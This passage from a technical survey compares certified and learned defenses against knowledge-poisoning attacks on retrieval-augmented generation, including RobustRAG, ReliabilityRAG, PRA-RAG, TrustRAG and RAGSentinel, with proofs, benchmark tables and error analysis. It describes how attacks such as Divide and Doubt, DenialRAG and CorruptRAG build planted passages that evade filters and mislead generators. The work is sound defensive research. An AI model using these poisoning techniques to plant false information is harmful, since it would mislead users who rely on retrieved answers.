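If $p$ is above one half, the probability that fewer than half of the T samples are clean is at most

$$\exp\big(-2T(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big).$$

Shen and colleagues give the example of $\eta_w = 0.1$, $s = 2$ and $T = 20$. Then $p$ is 0.81, and the failure probability is at most $\exp(-40 \times 0.31^2)$, or about 2.1%. So at least half of the samples are clean with a probability of at least 97.86%. RobustRAG's guarantee has no random element, but here an attack's success depends partly on which samples are drawn.

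How many poisoned passages this allows depends on where they rank. With fifty passages and the weights above, the top passage has a weight of about 0.10, which matches the example. The bottom 25 have a combined weight of only about 0.07, so an attacker who controlled all of them would do less damage than one who controlled the top passage. An attacker who controls the top two has a weight of 0.19, which raises the bound on the failure probability to 38%. With the top three, the bound is 97%, which guarantees almost nothing.

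The experiments fell well short of the 97.86%. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, one ordinary injected instruction at the top of fifty results entered the chosen set on 61.4% of questions. Shen and colleagues explain that many retrieved passages are irrelevant, and filtering them out increases the planted passage's share of the weight. On average, only 26% of the passages for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word. If only that share of the honest weight remained, the top passage's weight would rise from 0.10 to about 0.30 and $p$ would fall to 0.49, slightly too low for the guarantee to apply. This rough estimate suggests that the relevant K is the number of useful passages, not the number retrieved.

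### Choosing among all possible groups

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating many answers. It forms every group of n passages out of K and turns each group into a vector by joining the embeddings (numerical representations) of its passages. It then picks the group whose vector is the center of the smallest ball containing more than half of all the vectors. The generator receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the text.

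The guarantee depends on how many groups the attacker can touch. There are $\binom{K}{n}$ groups, and $\binom{K-B}{n}$ of them contain no poisoned passage, so B poisoned passages touch

$$\binom{K}{n} - \binom{K-B}{n}$$

groups. The method needs a clean majority:

$$\binom{K-B}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

With K = 10, grouping passages in pairs gives 45 groups. Two poisoned passages appear in 17 of them, leaving a clean majority of 28, but three appear in 24, leaving only 21 clean. Pairs therefore tolerate two poisoned passages, while single-passage groups tolerate four, since six of the ten are then clean.

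The same question arises for RobustRAG's separate groups, where each poisoned passage can spoil one group and the clean groups need to outnumber the spoiled ones. The tolerances for ten passages turn out to be identical:

| Passages per group | All possible groups | Separate groups | Poisoned passages tolerated, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 1 |
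| 4 | 210 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 2 | 0 |

Forming every combination therefore doesn't increase tolerance here. Its advantage is that any two passages appear together in some group, whereas separate groups only combine neighbors in the ranking. The table gives only the limit set by a majority of groups, and RobustRAG's certificate can be weaker, as the keyword thresholds showed.

By default, Tan and colleagues use K = 8 passages in groups of n = 3, which tolerates one poisoned passage. One passage appears in 21 of the 56 possible groups, and two would appear in 36, a majority. Their main experiments planted one passage, within this limit. A further experiment with K = 20 planted four. With groups of three, that leaves 560 of 1,140 groups clean, just under half, and the share is smaller for larger groups. The attack still succeeded at most 3% of the time, but the certificate didn't cover this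 case.

PRA-RAG also certifies something weaker than a correct answer. Its theorem limits the angle by which an attack can move the chosen vector, but the limit is wide. Against PoisonedRAG, the average limit was 1.23 to 1.37 radians (70 to 79 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 100 to 109 degrees with Vicuna-7B. Unrelated vectors are 90 degrees apart, so a limit this large hardly constrains what the generator reads. The attack success rate in the same experiments was 3% or less, a good result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

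A clean majority doesn't ensure that the chosen group is clean. Tan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large ball contains a majority of clean vectors. With ten passages in pairs and two poisoned, for example, the ball has to hold 40 of the 45 vectors, and since only 17 can be poisoned, at least 23 are clean. But the center of that ball could still be a poisoned group. To exclude this, they assume that groups containing a poisoned passage lie some distance away from the clean ones, which seems at odds with their description of the method as relying solely on the clean majority. An attacker who copies a true passage and changes one name, as was done for RAAT, might produce a vector very close to a clean one.

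When there are more than 200 groups, the software examines a random sample of 200. Tan and colleagues prove that the sampled ball is probably no larger than the true one. A certificate requires that it be no smaller, because a ball that is too small understates how far the attacker could move the result. They acknowledge that they can't prove this without further assumptions, but report that the two balls agreed to within about 3% in their tests. With groups of three, there are more than 200 groups once K reaches 12, so the limit is an estimate from that point on.

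### A proof compared with an attack test

Unlike a measured attack success rate, which covers only the attacks that researchers ran, a certificate covers every attack within its budget, including ones that nobody has invented. But it may be too pessimistic, because certification can fail on a question even when no attack within the budget would succeed.

Certified accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and accuracy under tested attacks gives an upper bound. For Mistral-7B with the keyword rule on RealtimeQA, certified accuracy against one poisoned passage in ten was 38%. Accuracy was 72% under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran, false evidence and injected instructions. Assuming the certification is sound, accuracy under the best possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

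A noise-trained generator that reads all its passages together has a certified accuracy of zero under this definition. It may be quite hard to fool, but nobody knows how to prove that for even one question, because one passage can change how the model interprets all the others. A noise-trained model could still write the separate answers inside RobustRAG, and training it to recognize when a passage doesn't answer the question might well improve the vote.

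Claims described as "certified" or "provable" can vary in strength. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that feeds the question and each passage to a separate language model and measures how the passage changes the model's internal state. The filter removes passages whose effect is unlike that of the majority. Under the paper's theorem, it recovers a set free of poison if the poisoned passages are a minority and their effects are clearly separate from those of honest ones.

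| Defense | What the proof promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The correct answer appears in the response, on each certified question | At most B of the K passages are poisoned |
| ReliabilityRAG, full search | Only honest passages reach the final prompt, with high probability | At most a fifth are poisoned, and the checker's errors are rare and independent |
| ReliabilityRAG, sampling | The same, with a probability that depends on T | Poisoned passages have little weight, and the contradiction graph works on mostly clean samples |
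| PRA-RAG | The chosen vector moves by at most a stated angle | Most groups are clean |
| RAGSentinel | Only honest passages reach the final prompt | Fewer than half are poisoned, and false passages stand apart inside a separate model |

All five need some form of honest majority, because without one the attacker's passages can look like the consensus. Only RobustRAG's proof also guarantees correct answers without relying on a model to tell true passages from false. The conditions about contradiction or separation depend on how a particular model responds to text the attacker writes. Quan and colleagues say in their introduction that a false claim leaves a trace that optimizing the text can't erase, but they concede in a remark beside the theorem that some false documents may not be separate. They tested three attacks by someone who knew the whole procedure but couldn't query the filter's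 separate model or compute its gradients. If the developers use a public model for the filter, an attacker could guess which one it is.

### What the guarantees cost

Processing passages separately makes it harder to answer questions that require combining them. Suppose someone asks which university the head of OpenAI attended, and one passage names Altman while another describes his education. A generator that reads either passage alone has to output "I don't know" or rely on parametric knowledge. Xiang and colleagues limit RobustRAG to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest breaking more complex ones into simpler questions. ReliabilityRAG gives the generator several passages at the end, but it would first discard any that yielded "I don't know" on their own.

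Larger groups help only a little. If an answer needs two particular passages out of ten, the share of groups of size n that contain both is $n(n-1)/90$, which is about 2% for pairs and 13% for groups of four. The share exceeds half only when n is at least 8, but tolerating even one poisoned passage requires n to be at most 4. So a rule that needs a majority of groups to contain the full evidence can't also protect against poisoning, at least when the evidence appears only once. The limit is less strict if other passages in the corpus state the same facts.

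The measured effect is less clear than the arithmetic. On HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require two passages, Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered clean accuracy from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B. With Mistral-7B, accuracy was 57%, slightly higher than without a defense. Perhaps the models already knew some of the answers, or one passage was often enough.

Clean accuracy also falls on simpler tasks, though estimates differ. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy on short answers dropped little or not at all with Llama 2 and by up to 9 points with GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues compared the defenses on GPT-4o-mini with ten passages and no attack, using different search results and GPT-4o as the judge. The first two columns are percentages of correct answers, and the third is a quality score out of 100.

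| Defense | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Writing biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 66.6 | 81 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 66 | 80.1 |

The keyword rule lowers scores by about 6 points on questions and 20 on biographies, where a list of keywords is a poor substitute for the sources. ReliabilityRAG recovers nearly all of this loss by passing on the original text, but its guarantee depends on the contradiction checker. On Natural Questions, PRA-RAG lost 1 point with Mistral-7B and 14 with Vicuna-7B.

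RobustRAG also takes more computing time than an undefended system. With ten passages in groups of one, its keyword rule needs eleven calls to the generator, ten for the separate answers and one for the reply. The separate calls are short and can run in parallel, so the keyword rule took only 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, and secure decoding took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long. Secure decoding needs the probabilities for every token, which made it impractical with GPT-3.5 because each token would have required a new call.

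ReliabilityRAG also needs ten separate answers and a final one, plus 45 comparisons between pairs of answers. Its sampling version makes 21 generator calls and 190 comparisons, however long the list is. PRA-RAG makes a single generator call and took about 6 seconds per question in Tan and colleagues' tests, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. That advantage disappears quickly as K grows, because the number of groups rises from 56 at K = 8 to 560 at K = 16, and the time per question with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions rose to 68 seconds. Sampling 200 groups cut this to 11 seconds, but the proof no longer applies.

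## How do learned and certified defenses compare under the same attacks?

At least three studies have tested RobustRAG and InstructRAG against the same planted passages, and one also included ReliabilityRAG. RobustRAG usually did better when the attacker could plant only one passage. When planted passages took up nearly the whole prompt, neither gave much protection, and RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover that case. None of the three studies appears to have used a generator fine-tuned with InstructRAG, so they compare certified aggregation with prompting, not with learned weights.

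### What the studies mean by InstructRAG

InstructRAG comes as a fine-tuned model or as a prompt. *DenialRAG* uses the name for skeptical instructions in the prompt. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses it for a system prompt that tells the model to explain how its answer follows from the retrieved texts, to judge from its own knowledge whether they help, and to answer from that knowledge if they don't. Chen and colleagues write only that they followed the official implementation. They probably used the prompt version, since they list the ordinary public weights of three generators and don't mention fine-tuning any of them.

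Fine-tuning might teach the model to weigh documents more consistently than these prompts can. It might also make the model easier to fool, since the training examples reward it for finding support in the documents.

### When planted passages fill the prompt

Chen and colleagues' attack, Divide and Doubt, plants five passages per question. GPT-5 mini writes the first four one at a time. For each, it picks a document style and a line of argument for the planted answer, and a running list of earlier choices discourages repeats. A small Gemma model checks that each passage supports the planted answer on its own. The software also compares the wording of every pair of passages using ROUGE-L, which scores overlap from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share. It sends passages back for revision if any pair scores above 0.25 or the average exceeds 0.22.

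The fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. For the OpenAI question, it might claim that many lists of chief executives rely on outdated filings and that a later check of company records showed that Tim Cook holds the job. Using one of the planted passages this way raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 6 to 7 points at every budget from two to five passages, averaged over all the systems tested.

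Chen and colleagues ran the attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B as generators. Both B and K were 5. The table gives the strict ASR of the black-box attacks, averaged over the three generators.

| Defense | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, Divide and Doubt |
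|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| AstuteRAG | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |

RAGuard here refers to the detector by Cheng and colleagues, which looks for passages that resemble the question too closely or whose parts differ unusually in how predictable they are to a language model. SeCon-RAG, like TrustRAG, combines a clustering filter with a check for conflicting claims.

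Attack success rates of 70% against RobustRAG and 92% against ReliabilityRAG do not contradict the defenses' proofs, because the proofs assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved passages, and this test broke that assumption. In a separate run on HotpotQA, the same retriever returned 98% of the planted passages in the top five, so the generator usually received only planted passages. On Natural Questions the share was about 73%, or between three and four passages out of five.

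RobustRAG's limit follows from its keyword threshold. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$. With five passages, at most five give an answer, so the threshold is at most $\min(0.3 \times 5, 3) = 1.5$. Only a planted answer that appears once can fall below this, so the rule can't certify any question against more than one planted passage in this setup, and the attacker had five. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other, which is the attacker's group when four or five of the five passages support Tim Cook.

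It is less clear why RobustRAG still lowered the ASR by about 20 points on HotpotQA when there were almost no honest passages to count. One possible reason is that the final generator receives a list of keywords instead of the persuasive passages, so it relies more on parametric knowledge. The list may also produce garbled answers, which the strict count treats as failed attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't report accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the remaining 30% of questions RobustRAG answered correctly.

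The same problem affects TrustRAG, which had one of the lowest rates. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran TrustRAG's released filter on PoisonedRAG's released passages for Natural Questions. The filter removed nearly all the planted passages, but on 84 of 100 questions it left nothing for the generator to read. In most of those cases, there had been no honest passage to keep. When nothing is left, TrustRAG asks the model to answer from its own knowledge, so its low ASR in this setting comes mostly from answering without retrieved passages.

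Divide and Doubt targets the similarity that such filters rely on. For HotpotQA, the average similarity between two passages planted for the same question, measured in the retriever's vector space, was 0.90 for PoisonedRAG and 0.71 for the new attack. TrustRAG uses a different encoder, but an experiment with Qwen indicates that variety among the passages mattered there too. When the attack limited how much wording the passages shared, 91% of them got through the clustering filter, compared with 43% without the limits. The limits also raised the ASR against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG from 27% to 44%.

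This is still a fairly weak adaptive attack, because Chen and colleagues got no feedback from the defended system. An attacker who gets such feedback can do far better. Kumar and Sahaym trained their own poison detector and then attacked it by rewording documents, querying the detector up to 500 times per document to check whether it let the document through. The detector missed 3% of PoisonedRAG's original passages (without the target question in front) and 98% of the reworded documents. None of these studies ran a comparable search against TrustRAG, and 29% is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

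### One planted passage among five

RobustRAG was designed for smaller attacks, such as the one in *DenialRAG*. The attacker knows the question, the correct answer and the planted answer, and may add one document of at most 100 words. The document includes the correct answer and gives a false reason for rejecting it. For a question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, the planted passage gives 24, then says that 23 is a common misconception because earlier summaries counted the two-part finale once. It ends by citing updated network records.

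The researchers compared this attack with four others that also plant one passage. They kept only questions that the undefended system answered correctly on a clean corpus, 100 from each of three datasets. Without a defense, the denial raised the attack success rate by an average of 17 percentage points compared with a passage that only asserted the wrong answer. Adding clean passages didn't help much. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B gave the planted answer on 93% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 83%, even when the planted passage was one of twenty. An undefended generator can therefore follow one passage that explains why the others are wrong, even when the large majority of passages in its prompt are clean.

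The next table gives DenialRAG's ASR under each defense, averaged over the three datasets.

| Generator | No defense | InstructRAG (prompt) | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 87% | 79% | 56% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 79% | 48% | 51% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 48% | 33% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% | 64% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 22% | 8% | 41% | 20% |
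| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 23% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

RobustRAG had a lower ASR than the InstructRAG prompt on every generator, and its results varied much less between models. The prompt barely protected Mistral 7B. On GPT-5.2, its ASR was within 2 points of RobustRAG's, and its average ASR was slightly lower for three of the other four attacks. Strong models can apparently follow an instruction to be skeptical, but small ones mostly can't. This doesn't extend to every prompt, since AstuteRAG was the best defense on GPT-5.2 but nearly useless on GPT-5-mini.

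The defense tests did not include GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study. Without a defense, DenialRAG succeeded against it on 31% to 44% of questions, depending on the dataset. CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated, succeeded on 69% to 91%.

The study doesn't report accuracy under any defense, and it counts an attack as successful whenever the planted answer appears in the reply. DenialRAG's passages encourage replies that mention both the correct and the planted answer, so a reply that discussed the planted answer and rejected it would still count as a successful attack.

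### Why RobustRAG still failed on four HotpotQA questions in ten

DenialRAG succeeded on 42% of HotpotQA questions against Llama 3.1 8B defended by RobustRAG. This appears to be a failure within RobustRAG's certified limit, because the attacker controlled only one of the five passages. The paper doesn't explain the failure, but its results contain some clues.

The choice of attack seems to matter little. Under RobustRAG, the five attacks all had success rates between 38% and 44% in this setting, compared with 55% to 92% without a defense. Attacks also succeeded more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions or MS MARCO in all 30 combinations of generator and attack. Something about HotpotQA makes attacks more likely to succeed, however persuasive the planted passage is.

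The most likely cause is that too few clean passages produce an answer. HotpotQA questions usually need facts from two passages, so a generator that reads each clean passage alone will often return "I don't know". The planted passage answers the whole question by itself. If no other passage produces an answer, $n$ is 1 and the threshold is $\alpha$ (0.2 or 0.3). The planted answer's count of 1 exceeds that threshold, so it survives and may be the only answer on the final list.

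Five passages may be too few for RobustRAG even on simpler questions. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, the threshold can't rise above 1 when K is 5. The rule removes only answers whose counts are below the threshold, so it never removes a planted answer with a count of 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it would remove that answer only if at least three honest passages yielded an answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that for most of its Natural Questions items, only one of the top five passages on a clean corpus supported the correct answer. A single planted passage would then compete with one useful honest passage, and the other three would support neither answer. *DenialRAG* doesn't state which $\alpha$ it used, but under either value a single planted passage would often get past the keyword filter, and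 the final answer would depend on what the model already knows.

Scoring may also account for part of the 42%. Chen and colleagues excluded HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions, but *DenialRAG* doesn't mention doing so. If the planted answer is "no" and the software searches for those letters anywhere in the reply, then "I do not know" counts as a success for the attacker. Running RobustRAG on the same questions with no planted passage would show how much of the 42% comes from such false matches.

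The result shows that limiting the attacker to one passage in five doesn't ensure that the honest answers win. This is consistent with RobustRAG's certificate, which covers only the questions on which the honest answers win under every possible attack.

### The number of planted passages reorders the defenses

The benchmark in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, called RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and seven defenses. It shares a generator (GPT-4o-mini), a retriever, a retrieval depth of five and two attacks with *DenialRAG*. The main difference is that the benchmark plants about five passages per question instead of one, and more than nine in ten of the retrieved texts were the attacker's. On Natural Questions, the ASR was:

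| Defense | PoisonedRAG, five planted | PoisonedRAG, one planted | CorruptRAG (rewritten), five planted | CorruptRAG (rewritten), one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 49% | 88% | 79% |
| InstructRAG (prompt) | 57% | 21% | 62% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 21% | 69% | 20% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 43% | 4% | 66% |

TrustRAG is the best defense against five planted passages but the worst against one, because its filter groups similar passages and a single planted passage has no match. RobustRAG shows the opposite pattern because a lone planted answer is easier to outvote. The two studies used different questions, scoring rules and prompts, which could explain a gap of 10 or even 20 points but are unlikely to explain one of 62.

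An attacker who knows that a system uses TrustRAG would plant one passage, while one who knows that it uses RobustRAG would plant as many as possible. Comparing the two defenses at a single value of B therefore gives one of them an easy test.

The benchmark also reports accuracy, which the other two studies leave out. The undefended system answered 82% of the Natural Questions items correctly on a clean corpus. With five CorruptRAG passages planted, accuracy was 4% with no defense, 37% with the InstructRAG prompt, 46% with RobustRAG and 70% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's lead probably depends on GPT-4o-mini already knowing many of these answers. The benchmark also found that TrustRAG often discarded all the retrieved texts even when none were poisoned. In most settings, TrustRAG's accuracy under attack was more than 20% lower than that of an undefended system on a clean corpus.

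The ranking of the defenses also depends on the attacker's goal. When the planted texts contained instructions to refuse to answer, the attack succeeded 85% of the time without a defense, 53% with RobustRAG, and 7% with the InstructRAG prompt. The InstructRAG prompt instructs the model to fall back on its own knowledge, so it can still answer. RobustRAG has no such instruction, and most of the passages it counted contained refusals.

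### Adding honest text

The benchmark's developers also tested what happens when the corpus contains more true information. For each target question they had GPT-4o-mini write either 5 or 30 texts that support the correct answer, and put the question at the start of each text so that it would rank well. They left the attack unchanged. Without any defense, the results for Natural Questions were:

| Supporting texts added per question | PoisonedRAG, share of retrieved texts planted | PoisonedRAG, ASR | CorruptRAG (rewritten), share of retrieved texts planted | CorruptRAG (rewritten), ASR |
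|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

Adding five honest texts lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate further than the InstructRAG prompt, AstuteRAG or RobustRAG did on the original corpus. The honest texts push planted ones out of the top five and give the generator more evidence for the correct answer. CorruptRAG again held up better. On MS MARCO, it still succeeded on 44% of questions with 30 honest texts added per question, because about half of the retrieved texts were still the attacker's.

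This experiment resembles the situation for popular topics, on which a large corpus repeats the same fact many times. A developer could not simply deploy it as a defense, because the researchers knew both the questions and the right answers. Questions about obscure facts lack the protection of this repetition, and people need retrieval most for those. The experiment also creates the conditions that certified aggregation needs, because several unpoisoned passages can each answer the question.

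### How test passages distort the comparison

Many evaluations use PoisonedRAG's passages, which are easy to spot because the attack's released code starts every planted text with the target question, word for word. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that at least eight used such passages. Another five used passages that stood out by their length or by repeating a fragment several times. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the defense, as deployed, removed unpoisoned passages.

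To measure how much defenses depend on the question included in PoisonedRAG's passages, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it and changed nothing else. On Natural Questions, the miss rate of their own version of RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%, and it still removed about 6% of honest passages. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages from a corpus of about 24,000 documents. In the Divide and Doubt results on HotpotQA, the attack success rate against RAGuard was 6% under PoisonedRAG and 64% under the new attack. This increase is consistent with a filter that relies on features of one attack's construction, though the new attack also changed several other things.

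Including the question in planted passages also affects how many of them the generator sees. In a test with TrustRAG's own retrieval setup, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted when the attacker included the question, compared with 2.4 when the attacker left it out. The standard test includes the question, which makes the attack easy for some filters to detect but also gives the attacker the majority that defeats certified aggregation. It can therefore overstate how well those filters work and understate how well RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do.

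ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check did badly in Kumar and Sahaym's tests for a related reason. On Natural Questions, their implementation let through 94% of the planted passages and removed 46% of the honest ones. But five of the ten candidates were planted, and even with a perfect checker the method works only if the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

These measurements come from small corpora (21,000 to 34,000 documents), with 40 test questions for each combination of corpus and attack. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt most of the defenses themselves and caution that their two warning signs, the copied question and unusual length, often fail to predict how a particular defense will perform. The finding on the copied question is the firmest, since it relies on the original attackers' text and a change that anyone can reproduce.

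The model that writes the false passages also affects the results. In RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG's ASR against GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions was 62% when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the passages and 84% when GPT-4.1 did. This 22-point gap is larger than the whole benefit of the InstructRAG prompt in several of the tests above. Two studies can therefore correctly report quite different results for PoisonedRAG if they used different models to write the passages.

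### What a hundred questions can show

Most of these figures rest on 100 questions. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $N$ questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which for $p = 0.8$ and $N = 100$ is $\pm 1.96 \times 0.04$, or about 8 points. An ASR of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 72% to 88%. Averaging over three generators helps less than it seems to, because all three answered the same 100 questions. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 questions.

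The differences between ReliabilityRAG and no defense (92% and 91%) and between InstructRAG's results under the two HotpotQA attacks (79% and 81%) could be due to chance. TrustRAG's fall from first place to last and RAGuard's jump from 6% to 64% are far too large for that.

The gap of 11 points between InstructRAG and RobustRAG under Divide and Doubt on HotpotQA is harder to judge. Since both defenses faced the same questions, what matters is how often they disagreed. Let $b$ be the number of questions on which the attack beat only InstructRAG, and $c$ the number on which it beat only RobustRAG. The margin on the difference is

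$$\pm \frac{1.96}{N} \sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

If $b = 11$ and $c = 0$ for a single generator, the gap is 11 points, which is larger than its 6-point margin. If $b = 26$ and $c = 15$, the gap is still 11 points, but the margin is 12, so the gap falls within it. The published totals don't include $b$ and $c$, although anyone with the individual answers could count them in minutes.

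## Can any defense choose between two equally plausible passages?

Testing on more questions would rank the defenses more precisely. But no defense, however well trained, can determine from the retrieved text alone which of two conflicting, equally plausible passages is correct.

Suppose someone asks who runs OpenAI, and the retriever returns two passages. According to one, the board met on Monday and confirmed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to the other, the board met on Monday and appointed Tim Cook. The passages are equally long, equally well written and from similar-looking sites. The system receives the same input whether Altman still has the job and an attacker wrote the Cook passage, or Cook has replaced him and an attacker wrote the Altman passage to bury the news.

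Let $a$ be the probability that the system answers "Altman" on this input, and $b$ the probability that it answers "Cook". The input is the same in both worlds, so $a$ and $b$ are too. The error rate is $1-a$ in the Altman world and $1-b$ in the Cook world. Since $a + b$ can't exceed 1,

$$(1-a) + (1-b) = 2 - (a+b) \ge 1.$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. A system that always answers "Altman" is never wrong in the Altman world and always wrong in the Cook world, and a system that flips a coin is wrong half the time in each. Training can change $a$ and $b$, but it can't bring the sum of the errors below 1. The same limit applies to a filter, a vote, or a person who has only those two pages, even with five matching passages on each side.

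Giving no answer makes the ASR zero in both worlds, but the system then answers correctly in neither, and the errors sum to 2.

This argument is derived from first principles, not taken from the RAG literature, though an equivalent may well exist in print. The general technique is Le Cam's two-point method from statistics, which also covers passages that are only roughly alike. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance between the inputs the system would see in the two worlds, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The two error rates then sum to at least $1 - TV$. If clues in the wording put the distance at 0.6, the error rates sum to at least 0.4, an average of at least 20%. The question copied into PoisonedRAG's texts is one such clue, and an adaptive attacker tries to remove these clues.

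### A false passage that retrieval can't screen out

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) describes a similar limit for the retriever. Its two defenses change how the retriever ranks documents. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, turns each fragment into a vector, and averages the vectors in many combinations. It ranks the documents once per combination and keeps those that appear most often among the top results. RAGMask hides a few words at a time and deletes those whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question.

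RAGPart and RAGMask both work well against irrelevant documents. In one attack, a language model paraphrased such documents until they ranked highly. On Natural Questions, with the retriever Contriever, at least one of them reached the results on 91% of questions without a defense, 6% with RAGPart and 8% with RAGMask. But RAGPart also lowered the share of questions for which the retriever found a correct document, from 78% to 54%.

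Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that neither defense helps against a false passage that ranks well without any tricks. For example, if someone asks where Mount Everest is, a passage that correctly places it between Nepal and Tibet and one that places it in Spain both match the question, because both are about its location. They conclude that a retriever without the relevant knowledge can't stop the false passage, and that the generator has to deal with it.

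Some retrievers do seem to favor true passages somewhat over false ones. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added five false passages per question to the corpus and, separately, five true ones written with the same prompt. With the DPR-Single retriever, a false passage ranked first on 54% of Natural Questions items, and a true one ranked first on 75%. With other retrievers, the gap was between 2 and 20 points. This preference is useful, but a false passage still ranks first about half the time.

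Leaving the decision to the generator works for Everest because any modern language model has learned where the mountain is. It doesn't work for the OpenAI question if the change came after training, because the generator then has only the same two passages as the retriever.

### What can break the tie

The proof assumes that the system has no information beyond the passages, so the only way out is to add some.

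| Extra information | How it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on the number of poisoned passages | An answer with more supporters than the attacker could have planted has at least one honest supporter | The attacker exceeds the bound, few honest passages answer the question, or the honest passages are out of date |
| Source reliability | A passage from a source that attackers can rarely write to counts for more | The attacker gets into a trusted source, or the system believes claims of authority in the text |
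| Parametric knowledge | An answer that matches what the model learned in training counts for more | The fact has changed since training, or the model never learned it |

Knowing that the attacker can plant at most one passage doesn't help with the original pair, because either passage could be the planted one. With three passages for Altman and one for Cook, the same bound rules out Cook as the correct answer, because all three Altman passages would have to be planted. Certified aggregation relies on this kind of reasoning.

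The reasoning assumes that honest passages are correct, but they can be outdated. On the day after a real change, nine old articles might still name Altman while one new article names Cook, with no attacker involved. RobustRAG's keyword rule, with its default settings and ten answers, would drop "Cook" because only one passage supports it. A rule that discards isolated claims to block planted passages will also discard the first true report of a change when no other passage supports it.

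Source reliability requires the system to record where each passage came from. Suppose that sources like the Altman passage's are right 95% of the time and sources like the Cook passage's 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one passage is true. The odds in favor of Altman are then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.80} = 4.75,$$

or a probability of about 83%. But the 95% is an average over everything such sources publish, and an attacker with one target question needs to compromise only one page. Authority claimed inside the passage is much weaker evidence, since AuthChain's attacker simply invents the endorsements. Search rank is a cheap substitute for reliability, and ReliabilityRAG uses it to settle ties. With Contriever, though, Su and colleagues found a planted passage in first place on 59% of Natural Questions items and 98% of HotpotQA items.

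### RAGSentinel: looking for the trace of a false claim

RAGSentinel, the filter by Quan and colleagues from August 2026, tries to go beyond counting answers by using the trace that a false claim is supposed to leave in a separate model's internal state.

The filter runs that model, the encoder, on the question alone and then on the question with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is a vector $\delta_i$ for passage $i$. The filter keeps only the dimensions that respond most, shortens unusually long vectors, and subtracts the average vector to remove what the passages have in common. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It scores each passage by the angles between its vector and that point and between its vector and its nearest neighbors, then sends the generator at most half of the passages (rounded up),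 those closest to the consensus.

Applied to the Altman and Cook passages, the calculation is perfectly symmetrical. Subtracting the average of two vectors leaves

$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 - \delta_2), \qquad z_2 = -z_1.$$

The two passages' vectors point in opposite directions, and every point on the line between them is a geometric median, so the method favors neither passage. The filter detects a false claim by its distance from the other passages, which works only if most passages are not poisoned.

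It can struggle even with one. Quan and colleagues retrieved ten passages and varied how many were PoisonedRAG's. Averaged over three datasets, the results were:

| Poisoned passages out of ten | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
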